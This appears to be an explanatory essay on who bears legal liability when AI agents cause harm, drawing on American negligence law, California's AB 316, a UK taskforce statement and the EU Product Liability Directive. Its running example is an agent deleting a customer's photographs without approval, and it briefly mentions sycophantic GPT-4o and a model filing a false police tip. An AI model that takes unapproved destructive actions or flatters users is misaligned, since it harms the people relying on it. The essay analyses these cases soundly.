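The conclusion follows only if "foreseen" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise is plausible if it refers to one act on one customer's computer, but the second is plausible only if it refers to kinds of harm. People are often held responsible for harm whose details they could not have known, as when a drunk driver hits someone without having known whom he would hit.

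### Particular acts and kinds of failure

Suppose the agent deletes something important in one task out of 100,000, and customers run a million tasks a month. The company should expect about ten such deletions a month, and the chance of a month with none is about one in 22,000. It can't tell which customers will lose their files, just as an insurer can't tell which houses will burn down, but both can estimate how many losses to expect.

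The company must also have a reason to think of deletion, which other people's experience can provide. OpenAI's safety reports give deleting cloud data without approval as an example of a seriously unwanted action. A company that lets an agent delete files can therefore hardly claim that it could not have imagined an unwanted deletion, though a model's fondness for goblins would have been much harder to predict.

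American negligence law makes a similar distinction, as *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains. An injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury and was connected to it closely enough for liability. To find a breach, most state courts don't require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. In an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both are negligent, although they owe very different damages.

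Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. The customer's lawyer would call it loss of data, while the company's lawyer might call it the deletion of photographs by an agent that mistook a backup for a duplicate. Any harm is unforeseeable if described narrowly enough, but a description as broad as "an AI system does something harmful" makes every harm foreseeable, so the requirement no longer limits liability. Abungu reports that state courts differ on this. Many look at the particular injury when deciding whether a duty existed, a few look only at general categories of risk, and courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at that stage.

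A foreseeable harm is not always a negligent one, because reasonable people accept some risks. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the balance as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose each of the ten monthly deletions costs a customer $5,000, a total of $50,000. The company could prevent them by asking customers to confirm every deletion. If that means 100,000 confirmations a month at ten seconds each, customers lose about 278 hours, worth $5,600 at $20 an hour. By Hand's formula, the company should ask.

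This calculation needs a failure rate, which the company may not know. Suppose it ran 10,000 tests and saw no unwanted deletions. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 3,300, or about 300 deletions a month. The company knows that its tests cannot rule this out, so it has equally good reason to watch the agent closely after release and to limit the damage in the meantime, for example by making the agent move files to a recoverable folder. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known as well as on what this one knew, so a company can't improve its legal position by choosing not to investigate.

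### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of this excuse comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Normally a machine's operator is responsible for what it does, or the manufacturer is if the machine was faulty. Matthias held that this is fair only if they have enough control over the machine, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. He argued that neither can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use, so it would be unjust to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. In his view, society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

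Most deployed language models differ from Matthias's machines because their weights stay fixed between updates, and their unexpected behaviour comes mainly from new contexts. A developer can therefore test the same weights it releases, which gives it more control than Matthias's manufacturer had. An agent that writes notes to itself and acts on them weeks later is closer to the machines he described.

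Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) answered the argument in the case of autonomous weapons by comparing them with other engineered products. Engineers build a bridge to meet an agreed level of risk, without promising that it will never collapse. If a machine fails more often than the agreed level, its makers are responsible. If the level was too lax, the people who set it are responsible. A failure within a well-chosen limit may be nobody's fault, but people have decided in advance to accept it. Applying this to a language model requires a measured failure rate, which doesn't exist for behaviour that nobody has defined.

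Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) replied that there are several kinds of responsibility, and that a gap in one need not be a gap in the others. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the lost photographs, but the company may still owe the customer an explanation, and its engineers still have a duty to prevent the next deletion. The company can also pay for the loss without having done anything wrong. Even then, people may want to punish someone when nobody deserves punishment. John Danaher (2016) called this the "retribution gap", and feared that they would pick an undeserving target.

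Abungu argues that the unpredictability of advanced AI results from "abstraction choices", in which developers give up interpretability and direct control to gain performance, and is not simply a fact about the technology. On this view, a developer that benefits from such a choice should not also be able to use the unpredictability as a defence. Abungu therefore proposes that American courts treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. This would apply only to whether the developer owed a duty. Courts would still decide breach and causation on the facts of each case.

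Abungu is right about many of the relevant choices. Somebody chose to use a general-purpose model for tidying computers, gave it permission to delete files, and decided not to require confirmation, and none of those decisions was unpredictable. Some unpredictability does come with any general-purpose model, since nobody can check its responses to every possible prompt.

### Who is in a position to foresee AI behaviour?

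Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot be expected to foresee how AI systems will cause harm, while the companies best able to find out have little incentive to do so. People tend to assume that anyone who writes fluently has common sense, and they extend this assumption to chatbots. But when Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop, it stocked tungsten cubes, which Rane thinks no human manager of a vending machine would do. Customers therefore shouldn't take the blame for failing to anticipate such behaviour.

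Developers are in a different position because they have staff, computing power and enough experience to know that surprises will happen. Rane concludes that developers of closed models have a duty to investigate how their models behave, try to correct harmful tendencies, and publish what they find. The law already treats some better-informed parties more strictly. For example, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer negligence from an accident involving something the defendant controlled.

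Rane puts non-determinism first among the foreseeable features of AI behaviour, but attributes it to GPU hardware and calls it "inescapable". That word is too strong, since Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical responses from ordinary GPUs by changing the software. The error does little to weaken Rane's wider argument, because a model can be faulty without being non-deterministic. Rane also describes an image classifier that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, which would be a fault even if the classifier gave the same answer every time. If variation between responses is avoidable, developers are also responsible for deciding to allow it.

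A more serious difficulty is that a developer can expect a surprise without knowing what it will be. Someone who knew only that AI systems behave strangely would not have known to protect the photographs. Rane answers that investigation can turn a general warning into specific ones, so what a developer can foresee depends on how hard it has looked.

To encourage this, Rane proposes that courts start by presuming that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. Developers could rebut this presumption with published analyses of a model's behaviour and independent tests on a representative sample of its actual uses. For models like ChatGPT, replayed conversations could supply that sample if the developer shared them with the testers.

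### "The AI did it"

Air Canada tried a version of the excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before the flight. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

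The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers, just as it was for the fixed pages. The ruling didn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted the answer. The case was a small claim in one Canadian province, and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

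Supporters of a California bill, AB 316, cited the case as a warning. The resulting law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), these defendants may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault.

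In a Californian court, the company that sold the tidying agent could therefore not escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the customer had told the agent to empty the folder, that a failing disk had already destroyed the photographs, or that the agent was so unpredictable that nobody could have foreseen a deletion of this kind.

Some legislators had expected the bill to do more. According to an earlier analysis quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system "acted unforeseeably". The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that it would do so, and warned that courts might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify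 which defences and evidence remained. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told the governor in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that the amendments had removed the opposition. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The Institute argued that an AI system has no bank account or liability insurance, so injured people would get no compensation if companies could shift the blame to it. Similarly, the negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot avoid liability by blaming the dog. The Institute also wanted to settle the question before companies spent years litigating it.

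Before the amendments, the trade group Chamber of Progress called the bill premature because it restricted what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when they should be liable. It predicted that the bill would reduce investment in California. TechNet thought the bill risked creating strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. The Assembly committee replied that the bill left the grounds for liability unchanged and removed only "a theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California. The Senate committee likewise knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. If the committees were right, the law probably changed less than either side suggested.

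### How would English courts treat it?

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. It is not binding, but courts are likely to consider it. The statement defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce links this autonomy to an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs.

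The taskforce nevertheless thinks that someone can usually be held responsible under existing law. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Like the American rule on breach, this exception concerns the kind of act, not the exact output. Liability will also depend heavily on what the system can do and how closely people supervised it, or should have supervised it.

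The taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, according to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). A child's deliberate act does not usually break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and an injury. For example, if an adult leaves matches beside a toddler, it is no defence that the toddler chose to strike one. Deka Chambers adds that some output from foundation models (large models with many possible uses) will inevitably be unforeseeable.

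Freshfields notes that when a chatbot makes a false statement, the negligence may lie in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. The same reasoning applies to the deleted photographs. A court can ask whether the company tested the agent on disks that contained backups, and why it allowed permanent deletion, without having to ask why the model generated a delete command at that moment.

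The answer may differ for the company that sold the agent and the developer of the underlying model. The taskforce considers foundation-model developers unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because people can use such models for almost anything. The maker of a narrow product, such as a tool for reading medical scans, has a better idea of what could go wrong. The taskforce's view seems fair when a model is new. But a developer that monitors how people use its model will learn about many of these uses, and should then find it harder to call them unforeseeable.

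Causation may be hard to prove when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did. If a company's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty, courts can draw inferences in the injured person's favour. The taskforce also suggests simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. For example, an expert with a full record of the agent's context and tools could rerun the task 1,000 times with a confirmation step and 1,000 times without it, then compare the number of deletions.

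One of the statement's conclusions could discourage safety work. An application developer that has issued updates to address risks may be more likely to have accepted a duty of care, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client not to start issuing them. A&O Shearman thinks other considerations will probably outweigh this concern, since a developer that withholds an update makes harm more likely and may turn out to have had a duty anyway.

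English law still leaves some losses with the victim. According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged that an AI system can cause harm even when the decision to deploy it was reasonable. Strict liability for defective products does not currently cover pure software. The taskforce concludes that if nobody was at fault and no contract applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the injured person bears it. This is the nearest legal equivalent to Matthias's gap.

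Some duties are exceptions because the law does not allow people to delegate them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the examples of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A hospital could be liable for harm from an AI diagnostic tool even if it chose and used the tool with care.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

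The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will close more of this gap for consumers. It applies to products first supplied from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to have the rules in national law. The 2024 text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December".

The directive counts software as a product, and its introduction treats AI developers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. Liability therefore depends mainly on how safe the agent was, and only secondarily on what its maker could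 foresee.

The rules cover death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The customer who lost her photographs could therefore claim. Jake Moffatt could not have used these rules, because he lost only money.

The directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to benefit from the opacity of their products. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the customer to prove the defect, but she can show that the agent was probably defective, the court must presume the defect unless the company rebuts the presumption. The court must also presume it if the company fails to disclose required relevant evidence.

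A manufacturer escapes liability if it can prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles the excuse from unpredictability but is much narrower. Because the standard is "objective", the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. The manufacturer must also show that the defect itself was undiscoverable, and here the defect would be the agent's tendency to delete valuable files rather than the particular deletion. If a feasible test would have revealed that tendency, the defence fails even if nobody ran the test.

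Rare defects could be harder to judge. Scientists know how to look for a one-in-a-million deletion, but running the millions of tests needed to find it may cost more than the product earns. The directive does not specify whether a defect counts as discoverable when the only adequate test is extremely expensive, so courts will probably have to decide.

A manufacturer's continuing control over a product limits its defences. Control includes the ability to supply software updates, so the developer of a hosted model normally keeps control for as long as it runs the service. If the developer argues that a defect was undiscoverable, courts can consider what was known throughout that period. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 with a fault that no existing method can detect. In June researchers publish a test that reveals it, and in July the model harms someone. On the natural reading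 of the text, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the fault was undetectable in January.

Continuing control also limits the separate defence that a defect arose after the product went on sale. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. If a model becomes dangerous because its developer changed the weights or the standing instructions, the developer cannot use this defence even if the original release was safe.

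National laws may still differ on undiscoverable defects. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that an exception in the directive lets a member state hold manufacturers liable even for such defects. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Hindsight, deterrence and the limits of monitoring

After an accident, people tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. They told another group that the city had declined the precautions and that a flood had followed. Most of this group judged the city negligent, although the city had acted on the same information. Rane cites research suggesting that people also rate a harm as more foreseeable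 when the victim is vulnerable, such as a child.

This should make people cautious about saying that a developer could easily have caught a failure. It would have been easy to test a model on copied web pages containing forms for sending tips to the police. But thousands of other tests would have been just as easy, and nobody knew before the false tip that this one would matter. Evidence from before the event is more reliable. For example, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

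Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide what anyone should have foreseen. But strict liability can drive useful products off the market. Suppose a health chatbot is worth $10 million a year to its users, earns its developer $1 million, and causes $2 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The developer keeps its profit under negligence law, and the injured people bear the $2 million. Strict liability turns that profit into a $1 million annual loss, so the developer may withdraw a chatbot that does far more good than harm.

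The developer could instead raise its prices, so that everyone who benefits from the chatbot helps compensate the few it injures. It could also buy insurance, though insurers may struggle to price failures that nobody has measured. If the chatbot caused $12 million of harm, withdrawal would be the right result. Whether strict liability deters too much therefore depends on both how much harm a product does and how much of its benefit the developer can charge for.

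A company may have a duty to monitor a model whose behaviour it knows is uncertain, but monitoring alone does not discharge its responsibility. If it finds a fault, it must still correct it, warn people, and meet any duty to report it. Some harm will also happen before the fault is found. If a company grades one response in 1,000, with a grader that catches 90 per cent of the bad ones it checks, about 3,300 bad responses will occur before it has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If each of those deleted a file, the company could have prevented most of the losses by making deletion reversible, and careful monitoring would be a poor defence for not having done so.
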